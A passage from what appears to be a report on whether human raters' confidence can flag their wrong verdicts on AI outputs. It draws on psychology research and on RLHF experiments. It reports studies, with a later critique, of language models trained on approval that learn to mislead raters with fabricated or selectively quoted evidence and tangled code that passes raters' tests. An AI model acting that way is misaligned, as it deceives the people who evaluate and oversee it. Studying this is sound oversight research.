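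A skipped question leaves the developer without a verdict, so Shah and Zhou also designed a version with several confidence levels. For instance, an "absolutely sure" answer could multiply the worker's reward by 1.5 if correct and by 0 if wrong, while a "moderately sure" answer could multiply it by 4/3 if correct and by 2/3 if wrong. Workers would then do best to skip when their confidence is below 50%, choose "moderately sure" between 50% and 80%, and choose "absolutely sure" above 80%.

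They tried both versions on nine tasks, ranging from labelling images to recognising speech, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each task had 35 workers on each version and another 35 on ordinary pay per correct answer. Workers using the new rules made far fewer mistakes on the questions they attempted. Because they may just have skipped the hard ones, the researchers also compared majority votes of between 3 and 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. In most cases the skip version still had fewer errors, often half as many or fewer, at a similar or lower cost.

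Workers on ordinary pay had no skip button, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment rule from the effect of offering the option. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary, partly because workers who used the rule for only a few tasks may not have fully understood it. Every question also had one right answer, and the theory assumes that workers know how likely they are to be right. The rule therefore does little to prevent confident errors, since a rater who is 95% sure of a wrong verdict will still give it.

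### Which doubts can an expert settle?

A rater who reports 60% confidence might lack knowledge, time, clear instructions or a preference. The percentage doesn't show which, and expert review is the right remedy for only some of these.

Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question that reaches a contractor with no scientific background. A cardiologist could settle that question, but a rater who understands the subject and has run out of time needs more time or a quicker way to check the answer. In that case, a second, equally skilled rater with a longer time limit might do as well as an expert for less money.

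When guidelines are unclear, raters may not report any doubt, because each can apply their own reading consistently and with full confidence. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. An expert in the subject has no special knowledge of which meaning the developer intended. Whoever wrote the guidelines can clarify them once for everyone, while sending each case to review would mean paying repeatedly to answer the same question.

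When a rater has no settled preference, an expert can only substitute a different opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, where the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They judged that in 25 cases the content gave no basis for a preference. For example, one person scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. In four cases the rater seemed confused about the task, and in one the rater seemed to have a real view that had not yet settled.

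These are the researchers' own readings of a few cases chosen for their inconsistency, so they don't show how common each kind of doubt is. The researchers propose excluding or downweighting ratings with no preference behind them, and improving how the question is asked when people form views on the spot. For confusion, they suggest better instructions or screening. A second look would also help, since any attentive reviewer would have caught the confused rater who gave 47 to an answer that merely repeated the user's prompt.

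The researchers argue against the simpler explanation that inconsistent raters aren't paying attention, because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and do well on clear-cut items. Inconsistency also pushes ratings in one direction, so averaging more ratings wouldn't remove this bias. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale.

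However, raters can be inconsistent without feeling doubt. One PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing, but could have been sure both times. When raters do report low confidence, a developer could ask a short follow-up question about why, and send an expert only the judgements where the rater lacked knowledge.

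### Response time as a sign of doubt

Raters may also reveal doubt without reporting it, by taking longer to decide. People often choose faster when they have a strong preference, and a developer can record the time without asking them anything. But some raters are slower than others, and some tasks take longer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) deals with the first problem by comparing response times only among the same rater's choices. If someone picks A over B in 1.2 seconds and C over D in 2.3 seconds, the method trains the reward model to put a wider gap between the scores of A and B than between those of C and D. It uses only the order of the times, so one very long pause doesn't distort the result.

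With simulated response times, this method matched the usual way of training a reward model while using 61% to 83% as much data. It did poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared text answers. The researchers grouped these comparisons by length as well as by rater. They suspect the recorded times were too long to be informative, because raters also had to grade the strength of each preference, fill in other categories and write justifications. Asking for a confidence percentage could cause the same problem unless the developer timed the verdict separately.

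Raters' own descriptions of a preference as "slight" or "clear" weren't much better. Using them raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. Using agreement among four raters raised it by 3.0 points, but collecting four ratings for every comparison costs much more than asking one person how sure they are. The study used all three signals to measure the strength of a preference, so its results don't show how well any of them would identify wrong ratings.

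Time limits make response time even less useful. In the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters typically used the full three minutes. Raters checking programs had 600 seconds and used an average of 540 for the model before RLHF and 558 for the model after it. When most raters use nearly all their time, response times vary too little to show who was unsure. Raters who learned that slow answers triggered a review could also change their pace, just as they can change a percentage they report. And a short response time doesn't show whether the rater accepted a right answer or a convincing wrong one.

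## Do people know when their own judgements are wrong?

Raters can report only the doubts they have, however well a developer designs the pay and the scale. Routing relies on people usually feeling less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, has studied the reasons for this since the 1970s. His explanation also predicts that the pattern will fail on questions that most people get wrong.

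### Confidence follows the popular answer

Koriat's *Subjective Confidence in One’s Answers* (2008) starts from a puzzling result in his earlier work. In 1975 he asked people to match pairs of foreign opposites, such as *chou* and *mei*, with English pairs such as "beautiful" and "ugly", including some from languages they had never heard of. They got 58% right, when guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy rose with their confidence, from 54% on the matches they called wild guesses to 66% on those they felt surest about.

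People had no obvious way to tell their good guesses from their bad ones in a language they didn't know. Koriat suspected that some sounds seem to suit some meanings, so that the match most people found natural was usually correct. People might then have been more confident when they chose the popular match, in which case their confidence predicted accuracy only because that match was usually correct. A year later he repeated the task with many pairs that most people get wrong. On those pairs, people were more confident in their wrong matches than in their right ones.

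The 2008 experiment tested the idea with 105 general-knowledge questions, each with two options. Forty-one psychology students answered them and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Koriat had deliberately included questions that tend to mislead people. Afterwards he sorted the questions by whether at least 28 of the 41 students had agreed on an answer, and whether that answer was correct.

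He measured resolution with a statistic called gamma. A student's gamma is based on every pairing of one of their right answers with one of their wrong answers in which the two confidence levels differ. It is the share of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, minus the share in which the wrong answer does. The last column of the table converts gamma into the first share, which is close to the area under the curve but leaves out ties.

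| Type of question | Number of questions | Average gamma | Right answer has the higher confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most students were right | 35 | +0.47 | 74% |
| No clear majority | 57 | +0.04 | 52% |
| Most students were wrong | 13 | −0.24 | 38% |

On the 13 questions that misled most students, they were right 23% of the time and 69% confident on average. They were more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one, but the difference was fairly small. When Koriat compared questions with majorities of similar size, students were 15.8 points more confident in the popular answer than in the other one if the popular answer was right, but only 4.8 points more confident if it was wrong. High confidence on misleading questions is therefore closer to useless for routing than to a reliable sign of error.

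Koriat split the students into a better-informed half, who got 63% right, and a worse-informed half, who got 53% right. Both halves were more confident in the popular answer, whether or not it was correct. The difference in knowledge was modest and the students all came from one university, so this doesn't show how experts would do. It does suggest that hiring slightly better raters would reduce the number of errors without making the remaining ones easier to find.

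Response time had the same weakness as confidence. Students reached right answers faster than wrong ones on questions that most of them got right, but the pattern reversed on questions that most got wrong. They were more confident in quick answers on every type of question. A developer who replaced confidence reports with timings would therefore tend to miss the same errors.

### The self-consistency model

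*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes an explanation for this. In this model, someone facing a question with two possible answers thinks of a few considerations, which can be facts, associations, images or hunches. People with similar experience draw them from much the same pool. Each consideration favours one answer and counts equally, and the person picks the answer that more of them favour. Afterwards, the person's confidence comes from their sense of how one-sided the deliberation was.

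Koriat assumes that people draw about seven considerations. When he asked people to list their reasons for and against the answers, they gave about three per question, but he thinks many considerations are hard to put into words. If a share p of the pool favours answer A, the chance that exactly k of the seven considerations favour it is:

$$P(k) = \binom{7}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{7-k}$$

In his worked example, 70% of the pool favours A. The table gives the full set of outcomes.

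| Split among the seven considerations | Person picks A | Person picks B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7 to 0 | 8.2% | 0.02% |
| 6 to 1 | 24.7% | 0.4% |
| 5 to 2 | 31.8% | 2.5% |
| 4 to 3 | 22.7% | 9.7% |
| **Total** | **87.4%** | **12.6%** |

Of the people who pick A, 38% have at least six considerations supporting their choice, compared with only 3% of those who pick B. People who pick A will therefore feel surer on average, whether or not A is correct.

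Suppose a developer escalated every verdict that rested on a 4 to 3 split, which is 32% of them. If A is right, the errors are the 12.6% of verdicts for B, and escalation would catch 77% of them. If A is wrong, the errors are the 87.4% of verdicts for A, and escalation would catch 26% of them. Escalating the same number of verdicts at random would catch 32% of the errors in either case.

Koriat checked the model against his earlier data. On 71 of 85 word pairs, people who chose the more popular match were more confident than people who chose the other one, and on 12 pairs they were less confident. On the general-knowledge questions, confidence averaged 71% for popular answers and 65% for unpopular ones, and the gap grew to about 20 points where nearly everyone agreed. Koriat acknowledges that earlier theories could be adapted to make the same predictions, so the pattern is better established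 than his explanation of it. The model also assumes, as a deliberate simplification, that every consideration has equal weight.

He also cites an experiment in which people who had to give four reasons for their answer were less confident in it than people who had to give one, presumably because a fourth reason is hard to find. A rating form that requires a long justification might similarly lower a rater's confidence, even when the verdict is right.

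### Asking the same person twice

On this account, confidence is an estimate of how likely the person is to give the same answer again. The students in the 2008 experiment answered every question twice and repeated 83% of their answers. The first time, they had been 73% confident in the answers they later repeated and 56% confident in the ones they changed. On the questions that misled most of them, they repeated wrong answers more often than right ones. Asking the same rater to judge an output again would therefore mostly confirm the confident errors.

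A second confidence report can still be useful. Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues, in *How the “Wisdom of the Inner Crowd” Can Boost Accuracy*, compared taking the higher of a person's confidence reports on the same question with averaging them. They call a question "kind" if most people get it right and "wicked" if most get it wrong. Their example of a wicked question is whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, because many Europeans would pick Sydney, the more famous city.

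In their simulations, averaging improved the confidence reports on both kinds of question. Taking the higher report beat averaging only when people answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. Averaging also did better in three sets of real data. The researchers recommend averaging as the default because people usually can't tell whether a question is wicked.

If a developer collects two reports from a rater, averaging them is safer, but it won't reveal a wrong verdict that the rater is sure of both times.

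### When the more confident person decides

A developer with two raters per output could settle their disagreements by taking the more confident rater's answer instead of paying an expert. Koriat tested something close to this in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), in two experiments with 40 pairs of students each. In the first, the students judged which of two irregular lines was longer. Koriat chose eight comparisons that most people get right and eight that most people get wrong. In the second, the students judged statements about geography, such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida", which many people wrongly believe. He analysed 14 statements that most people judge correctly and seven that most people misjudge.

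Each student first answered alone and gave a confidence level. Koriat then calculated how accurate a pair would be if it always adopted the more confident student's answer. This rule was more accurate than the average student on questions that most people got right, but on questions that most people got wrong, it was right 30.8% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the average student. The less confident student's answer would have been right about 36.8% of the time on those questions.

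Across all items, the more confident student was right 61.8% of the time and the less confident one 60.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. This result depends on how many misleading items Koriat included. With an ordinary mix of questions, confidence would have been a better guide to which student was right.

The students also discussed each item and agreed on a joint answer, which made both effects stronger. In the geography experiment, accuracy rose from 79% to 89% on the statements most people judge correctly and fell from 34% to 21% on the misleading ones. Discussion also made people more confident in their mistakes. When pairs gave a wrong joint answer about a misleading pair of lines, their confidence rose from 72% before discussion to 80% after. When students later judged the geography statements alone again, they got only 26% of the misleading ones right, down from 34% at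 the start.

Under the self-consistency model, this would happen because people draw on a shared pool of considerations. If most of those considerations favour the wrong answer, two people who share their reasoning will end up with more reasons to choose it. For the same reason, confident agreement between two raters is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems, unless they know different things or have checked the output in different ways.

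Discussion doesn't always make mistakes worse. Koriat cites research on reasoning problems with demonstrably correct answers, in which people often gave up a wrong answer when they heard a good argument, even from someone less confident. The students in his own study had no ruler or map to check their answers, so a rater who can run a program and show that it fails is in a better position than they were.

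### Doctors who decide whether to ask for help

Doctors route their own judgements in everyday practice. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can order a test, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist, and one who feels sure can go ahead with treatment.

In an online experiment, 118 general internists from across the United States diagnosed two easier and two harder written cases. For each case, they saw the patient's history first, then the physical examination, general test results and the definitive test result. After each stage, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive result, they also said what further help they would want, such as tests, second opinions, referrals or reference materials.

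The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. More confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests, so the doctors were using their confidence to decide when to look further, even though it was only slightly lower on the harder cases. They did ask for more reference materials on the harder cases, which suggests that they noticed some of the difficulty.

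The study used only four cases, so its results depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. The averages also compare easy cases with hard ones, so they don't show whether a given doctor was less sure of a wrong diagnosis than of a right one. But they do show that a single confidence threshold could let through most of the errors in a difficult subject if raters' confidence changes as little with difficulty as these doctors' did.

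*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviews 77 studies of confidence in diagnosis. Only 33 analysed how well confidence matched accuracy, and those found little evidence of a good match. Some studies reported overconfidence and others underconfidence. The reviewers didn't assess the quality of the studies, and more than half of the 77 used written cases instead of real patients, so their conclusion summarises the literature but doesn't measure how well doctors' confidence matches their accuracy.

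Experience didn't always bring clinicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, but experienced clinicians did seem better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence accordingly. Routing depends on raters making this adjustment, so it may work better with raters who know the subject.

The review also reports that clinicians became more confident when researchers gave them extra information about the patient, even if it had no diagnostic value. Misleading details in a patient's history led both novices and experienced clinicians to wrong diagnoses, while their confidence stayed fairly high. A long AI answer full of accurate but irrelevant detail might affect a rater similarly, though the reviewed studies didn't test that.

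Doubt also did not always lead clinicians to seek help. In one study, hospital doctors with lower confidence ordered more tests, but in another, higher confidence was associated with more referrals to specialists. Doctors may refer a patient because the diagnosis is clear and requires specialist treatment, rather than to get a second opinion, so referral rates are a poor guide to how often raters would escalate.

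Feedback during training helped make confidence more accurate, and so did telling clinicians to consider specific alternatives to their diagnosis. Asking them to reflect on their decision without further guidance did not help. For raters, the equivalent of considering alternatives would be to say how the output could be wrong before saying how sure they are.

### Judging material made to deceive

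Research on lies and fraudulent emails covers situations where someone is trying to make the wrong answer look right to the person judging it, which nobody was doing in the quiz questions and medical cases.

*The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 independent samples of people judging whether others were lying. The average correlation between accuracy and confidence was 0.04, which was not significantly different from zero. People were more confident when they judged a message to be truthful, whether or not it was.

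If raters behave the same way, a single threshold will let approvals through more easily than rejections, which is another reason for developers to set separate thresholds for the two.

In the same analysis, however, people were more confident when the message they were judging was true than when it was a lie. Lies may therefore have caused some unease even in people who went on to believe them. If so, a router could make some use of that unease, but the effect wasn't enough to produce a useful correlation between confidence and accuracy overall.

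A later meta-analysis, on adults judging whether children were lying, did find a positive correlation between confidence and accuracy. Gongola, Scurich and Quas (2017) combined 45 experiments with 7,893 adults and 1,858 children. According to Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, which summarises their paper, the correlation was "meager at best", so the researchers advised against treating confidence as a strong sign of accuracy. Adults recognised 64% of true statements but only 48% of lies, which was no better than chance. Professionals such as police officers and social workers did only slightly better than other adults.

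The weak correlations in lie detection may reflect how hard the task is rather than a failure to notice one's own mistakes. Adults in the children's experiments were right just 54% of the time, and people who are guessing can't tell which guesses are lucky. A rater who understands an output well enough to judge it correctly most of the time could have doubts that better predict their mistakes.

Judging phishing emails is a closer comparison. These emails imitate legitimate messages to steal passwords or install malicious software. Readers must judge them from the message alone, without a face or voice. They tend to contain a flaw that a careful reader can find, such as a web address with one letter changed. In two experiments, 250 people read 19 phishing emails and 19 legitimate ones, said which were which, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

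People asked to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones were right 67% of the time, well above chance, but were 85% confident on average. They were reasonably well calibrated on legitimate emails unless they claimed to be certain. On phishing emails, they were overconfident at every level except when they said they were guessing. When they were 90% to 99% confident in their judgement of a phishing email, they were right only 56% of the time.

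The differences between individual emails matter most for routing. The easiest phishing email fooled 15% of readers and the hardest fooled 85%, yet average confidence was between 80% and 90% for every email in the experiments. Someone who saw only the confidence reports would have had little chance of picking out the emails that fooled the most readers.

Resolution, on the scale used earlier for Ana and Ben, averaged 0.03, and even this may overstate how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The researchers sorted each person's 38 judgements into six bands of confidence. With so few judgements, the share of right answers varies between bands by luck, so people whose confidence had nothing to do with their accuracy could still average nearly 0.03. The score for phishing emails alone was higher, at 0.07, but luck plays a larger part in it because it rests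 on only 19 judgements per person.

The scores still carried some information. People did better on phishing emails when they were certain than when they said they were guessing. The second experiment included records from participants' home computers, and those with better resolution were somewhat less likely to have malicious files on their machines. This is weak evidence, because the correlation was only −0.27 and 84 of the 93 people in that comparison had such files.

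### From quizzes and emails to AI outputs

Koriat's findings should apply to raters to the extent that raters draw on the same considerations as each other. Raters on a project read the same guidelines and the same output, and many have similar training. If a wrong answer contains something most raters take as a sign of quality, such as a precise statistic, most will approve it with confidence. The same will happen with any wrong answer that brings to mind more reasons to approve it than to reject it.

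Koriat's students took seconds over each question and couldn't look anything up. A rater may have several minutes, a passage to search or a program to run, and such a check can bring in evidence that wasn't in the shared pool. A rater who runs out of time or sees no reason to check loses this advantage.

The deception experiments also differ from rating in what participants expected. They knew that some of the messages were false, and half the emails were phishing, compared with less than 1% in real life. Watching for deception probably made them more careful than usual. Raters also know that outputs can be wrong, but both the actual share of wrong outputs and the share they expect vary from project to project.

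None of these studies shows how often raters meet outputs that mislead most people. Koriat picked his questions to include such cases, so 13 in 105 isn't an estimate of how common they are. The self-consistency model can illustrate why that frequency matters a great deal. Suppose raters judge 1,000 outputs, 70% of the considerations favour the popular verdict on each one, and the developer escalates every verdict that rests on a 4 to 3 split.

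| Share of outputs on which the popular verdict is wrong | Ratings escalated | Errors | Errors caught | Capture rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 324 | 126 | 97 | 77% |
| 10% | 324 | 201 | 110 | 55% |
| 30% | 324 | 350 | 136 | 39% |

When a tenth of the outputs are misleading, they account for 87 of the 201 errors, and the capture rate falls from 77% to 55%. The number of escalated ratings stays at 324 throughout, so a developer who tracked only the reviewers' workload would see no change as the outputs became more misleading. Real raters' confidence won't follow the model this neatly, so the figures indicate only the direction and rough scale of the effect.

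## How sure are raters when a model trained on approval misleads them?

Wen and colleagues had people judge the outputs of language models before and after RLHF and asked how sure they were. RLHF trains a model on its judges' approval, whereas the quiz questions and phishing emails in the psychological studies didn't come from a system trained that way. The researchers describe their work as the first systematic study of RLHF unintentionally making a model misleading. The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters each, and the researchers call their findings on confidence preliminary.

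### Two tasks with known answers

The first task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The researchers cut each question down to two answers, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model picked an answer and wrote an argument for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which few people could read properly in the three minutes allowed. Most raters would have had to skim the passage and rely on the argument.

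The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test. Raters had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs.

For the questions, the researchers trained two versions of Meta's Llama 2, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For the programs, the researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded DeepSeek-Coder for passing the two simplest tests. This was meant to imitate raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

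The reward imitated raters' verdicts fairly closely. It correlated with them at 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement, while raters' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. Raters' verdicts correlated less with the gold labels for correctness, at 0.49, as they would if raters tended to make the same mistakes. In Koriat's model of confidence, people feel surest about the answers that others would also give, so routing low-confidence judgements to review would tend to miss mistakes that raters share.

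The researchers hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the questions and 20 students, mostly of computer science and electronic engineering, to judge the programs. After a practice round of ten items, they dropped people who did badly, agreed blindly with the model or submitted text that looked like ChatGPT's. That left 35 raters for the questions and 10 for the programs. The raters didn't know which version of a model had produced an output, and none judged the same question twice.

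### What the raters accepted

RLHF made raters worse at judging in all three set-ups.

| Set-up | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after RLHF | All wrong ratings before RLHF | All wrong ratings after RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, reward model trained on similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
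| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false approval columns give the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The increase therefore can't come from the trained model failing on different questions.

With two possible answers, random guessing would be wrong half the time. In the first set-up, raters who had the passage were wrong more often than that after RLHF. They had not done much better than guessing before it, so their confidence was unlikely to show which of their judgements were wrong.

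Error rates rose for 71% of raters in the first set-up, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten raters and the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Raters didn't put in less effort either. They spent at least as long on the trained model's outputs, and those judging programs wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

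### What made wrong outputs convincing

Raters also explained their verdicts in writing, which gives some idea of what persuaded them. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer before RLHF and fitted it better afterwards. The trained model also argued consistently for one answer, while the original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's reasoning still contained errors, but they were harder to spot.

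Checking an argument against the passage didn't always help, because the trained model also picked out real lines that seemed to support a wrong answer. One question asked whether the rulers in a science-fiction story were robots or aliens. The original model and the trained model both wrongly answered that they were aliens and quoted the story. A rater rejected the original model's argument because its quotation didn't rule out robots. The trained model's argument persuaded a rater that it "provides the evidence needed".

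When raters judged programs, their own tests could mislead them. Incorrect programs from the original model typically failed the first test a rater tried. But one program from the trained model passed all four tests a rater ran, and the rater declared it correct with 100% confidence, although it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

The trained model's programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated logic. On one problem, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. Yet the rater found the flaw in the original model's program, because its structure was clear enough to reveal a missing condition. The trained model's program was too tangled to follow, so the rater relied on three tests, all of which the program passed. Raters also tended to look for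 lines likely to crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote fewer of those.

Tone may also have played a part. Wen and colleagues cite *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) as evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive, and other studies as evidence that they approve flattering and long-winded ones. Their own experiment can't isolate the effect of tone, because RLHF changed the evidence, logic and style of the arguments together. A cleaner test would show raters hesitant and assertive versions of the same wrong answer and compare how confident they report being. Approval rates alone wouldn't be enough, because routing depends on confidence, and a rater might approve an assertive answer while still doubting it.

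### How confident the false approvals were

The researchers also looked at how confident raters were when the output was wrong. On the questions, RLHF led raters to approve more wrong answers with 100% confidence. On the programs, the additional false approvals came mainly at 75% confidence. The researchers suspect that raters knew the programming problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. They report the direction of these shifts in the text but not their size.

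Every false approval had a stated confidence of 75% or 100%, because the scale counted only figures above 50% as approval and the next step up was 75%. If a developer had escalated only the "unsure" ratings, it would have caught none of them. Escalating everything below 75% would have had the same result, because 50% is the only level of confidence below that threshold on this scale.

Reviewing the "unsure" ratings could still have corrected some mistaken rejections, but it couldn't have reduced false approvals. The analysis counted "unsure" as a rejection, so these ratings were errors only when the output was correct.

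To reduce those, a developer would have to escalate approvals made at 75% confidence as well. How much this would help depends on how many of the false approvals were made at 75% confidence and how many at 100%. Just to bring the false approval rate back to its level before RLHF, review would have to correct 37% of the false approvals in the first set-up, 33% in the second and 38% in the third. If the reviewer also accepted one in five of the wrong outputs, the developer would need to escalate between 42% and 48% of the false approvals.

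For the programs, the researchers' description gives a rough lower limit on the share of false approvals made at 75% confidence after RLHF. The false approval rate rose by 18.3 percentage points, from 29.6% to 47.9%. If more than half of that rise came at 75% confidence, then at least 9 of every 48 false approvals, about a fifth, were made at that level. The true share could be much higher, because some of the false approvals before RLHF were probably made at 75% too. For the questions, the additional errors came at 100% confidence, so no threshold would catch them.

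The drawback of escalating approvals made at 75% confidence is that some of them are correct. Suppose raters judge 1,000 programs, of which 350 are correct. At the error rates measured after RLHF, they would approve about 311 of the 650 wrong programs and 204 of the correct ones. The table assumes that half of the correct approvals are made at 75% confidence and that the reviewer makes no mistakes. The split of the false approvals by confidence is invented.

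| Share of false approvals at 75% | Approvals escalated | False approvals caught | Correct approvals reviewed | False approvals left |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 180 | 78 | 102 | 233 |
| 50% | 258 | 156 | 102 | 155 |
| 75% | 335 | 233 | 102 | 78 |

Before RLHF, raters would have falsely approved about 192 programs. If raters are 75% confident in a quarter of their false approvals after RLHF, escalation still leaves more than that, but if they are 75% confident in half, it leaves fewer.

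In each row, at least 43% of the escalated approvals are errors, which is above the 25% needed to break even in the earlier cost example. But about 60% of all 515 approvals are errors too, so the developer could justify checking every approved program without asking raters how sure they were. Confidence would matter more with a stronger model, whose approved outputs are mostly correct, because checking them all would waste far more reviews. Raters would also need to report 100% confidence more often for correct programs than for wrong ones. If they report 75% for nearly every program because programming is hard, their reports can't separate the two.

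The programming bonus also discouraged raters from choosing "unsure", so some who approved at 75% may have been less sure than that. If the payment rule had rewarded honest reports, some of them might have chosen "unsure", and escalating only the "unsure" ratings would then have worked better than the experiment suggests.

### What changed when the reward was correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward. The question-answering model earned it only for choosing the correct answer, and the programming model only for passing every APPS test. The researchers then repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 items. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than with the imperfect rewards.

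On the programs, raters reported more confidence and became better calibrated. On the questions, only the model's choice of answer counted, not how well it argued. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters tended to choose "unsure".

This is encouraging for routing in one respect. Raters on the same tasks, with the same time limits and the same scale, reported doubt when the output gave them a reason to, so their readiness to approve wrong answers with full confidence wasn't a fixed habit. But their doubts about the questions depended on the quality of the argument, and a correct answer could come with a weak argument. Routing would have sent those answers to review too, spending money to confirm some of the work of a model that had actually improved.

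### A dispute about the training

The strength of these results depends on how closely the experiment resembled ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the study's code and found that the models had not received information they needed.

In the question-answering task, both reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story. They couldn't check claims against the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training was given the story, but the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified between 86% and 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. With so little information,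 a model can do little better than guess an answer and argue for it. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original training, the models learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the set-up for the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 because it can take in longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they put the shortened stories back but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, as it had originally, so the change of model or prompt must have made some difference too.

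The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest the limit may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. They didn't retrain the programming model, so it's unknown how much of the effect this explains.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real raters also work with limited information. That is a reasonable defence of a reward model that can't see the passage, since a rater with three minutes can't check most of it either. It is a weaker defence of shortening the stories, because a developer who wanted correct answers would have no reason to hide text from the model that has to answer. The original paper presented its training as standard practice, but that description now looks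 too generous for the question-answering task.

The critics think the flaws inflated the reported effects, but they don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The dispute affects some of the findings relevant to routing more than others. The raters were real people who had the full passage, and they approved wrong answers with complete confidence. The experiment is still good evidence of how people react to arguments that a model has learned to make persuasive without knowing the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how often ordinary training produces such arguments. At the original accuracy of about 50%, with raters approving 70% of wrong answers, about 35% of all outputs would be wrong but approved. At 72% accuracy and the same approval rate for wrong answers, that figure would fall to about 20%.

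The re-run measured the model's accuracy and the reward model's scores but included no human raters, so nobody knows whether raters would still accept 70%. A model that can read the whole story may make fewer mistakes but more plausible ones, or it may argue less convincingly when it is wrong. The re-run therefore neither confirms nor overturns the finding about confidence. That finding still needs a test with properly trained models, and preferably with raters of different ability, which Wen and colleagues didn't compare.

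### When people doubt flawed text that they accept

People sometimes rate a flawed text highly but doubt their rating. Raters in the RLHF experiment couldn't report that doubt, because approving an output meant claiming at least 75% confidence. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people in the United States read 32 comments on news stories, 16 of which contained a logical fallacy. They rated how sound each comment's reasoning was, from 1 to 5, and separately rated their confidence in that judgement, also from 1 to 5.

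Average confidence was nearly the same for comments with fallacies (3.86) as for the others (3.90). Routing by confidence depends on whether raters are less sure when they miss a fallacy. The averages are a poor guide to this because they combine those raters with the ones who spotted the fallacy, gave the comment a low mark and had good reason to feel sure.

Comparing types of fallacy gives slightly more direct evidence. Participants were less confident about the fallacies that fooled them more often. They gave relatively high marks to hasty generalisations, which draw a broad conclusion from a few cases, and to false dilemmas, which present two options as if there were no others, but they were relatively unsure of those marks. They gave low marks to slippery-slope arguments, in which a small step supposedly leads to disaster, and to appeals to what most people believe, and they felt surer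 of these. The researchers suggest that people may have sensed a problem with hasty generalisations without being able to identify it.

Nahar and colleagues connect this with a 2025 experiment on hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI model makes up. Participants rated minor hallucinations as relatively accurate but reported lower confidence in those ratings. If paid raters behave the same way, a developer could catch some false approvals by asking for the verdict and the confidence in separate questions and escalating low-confidence approvals.

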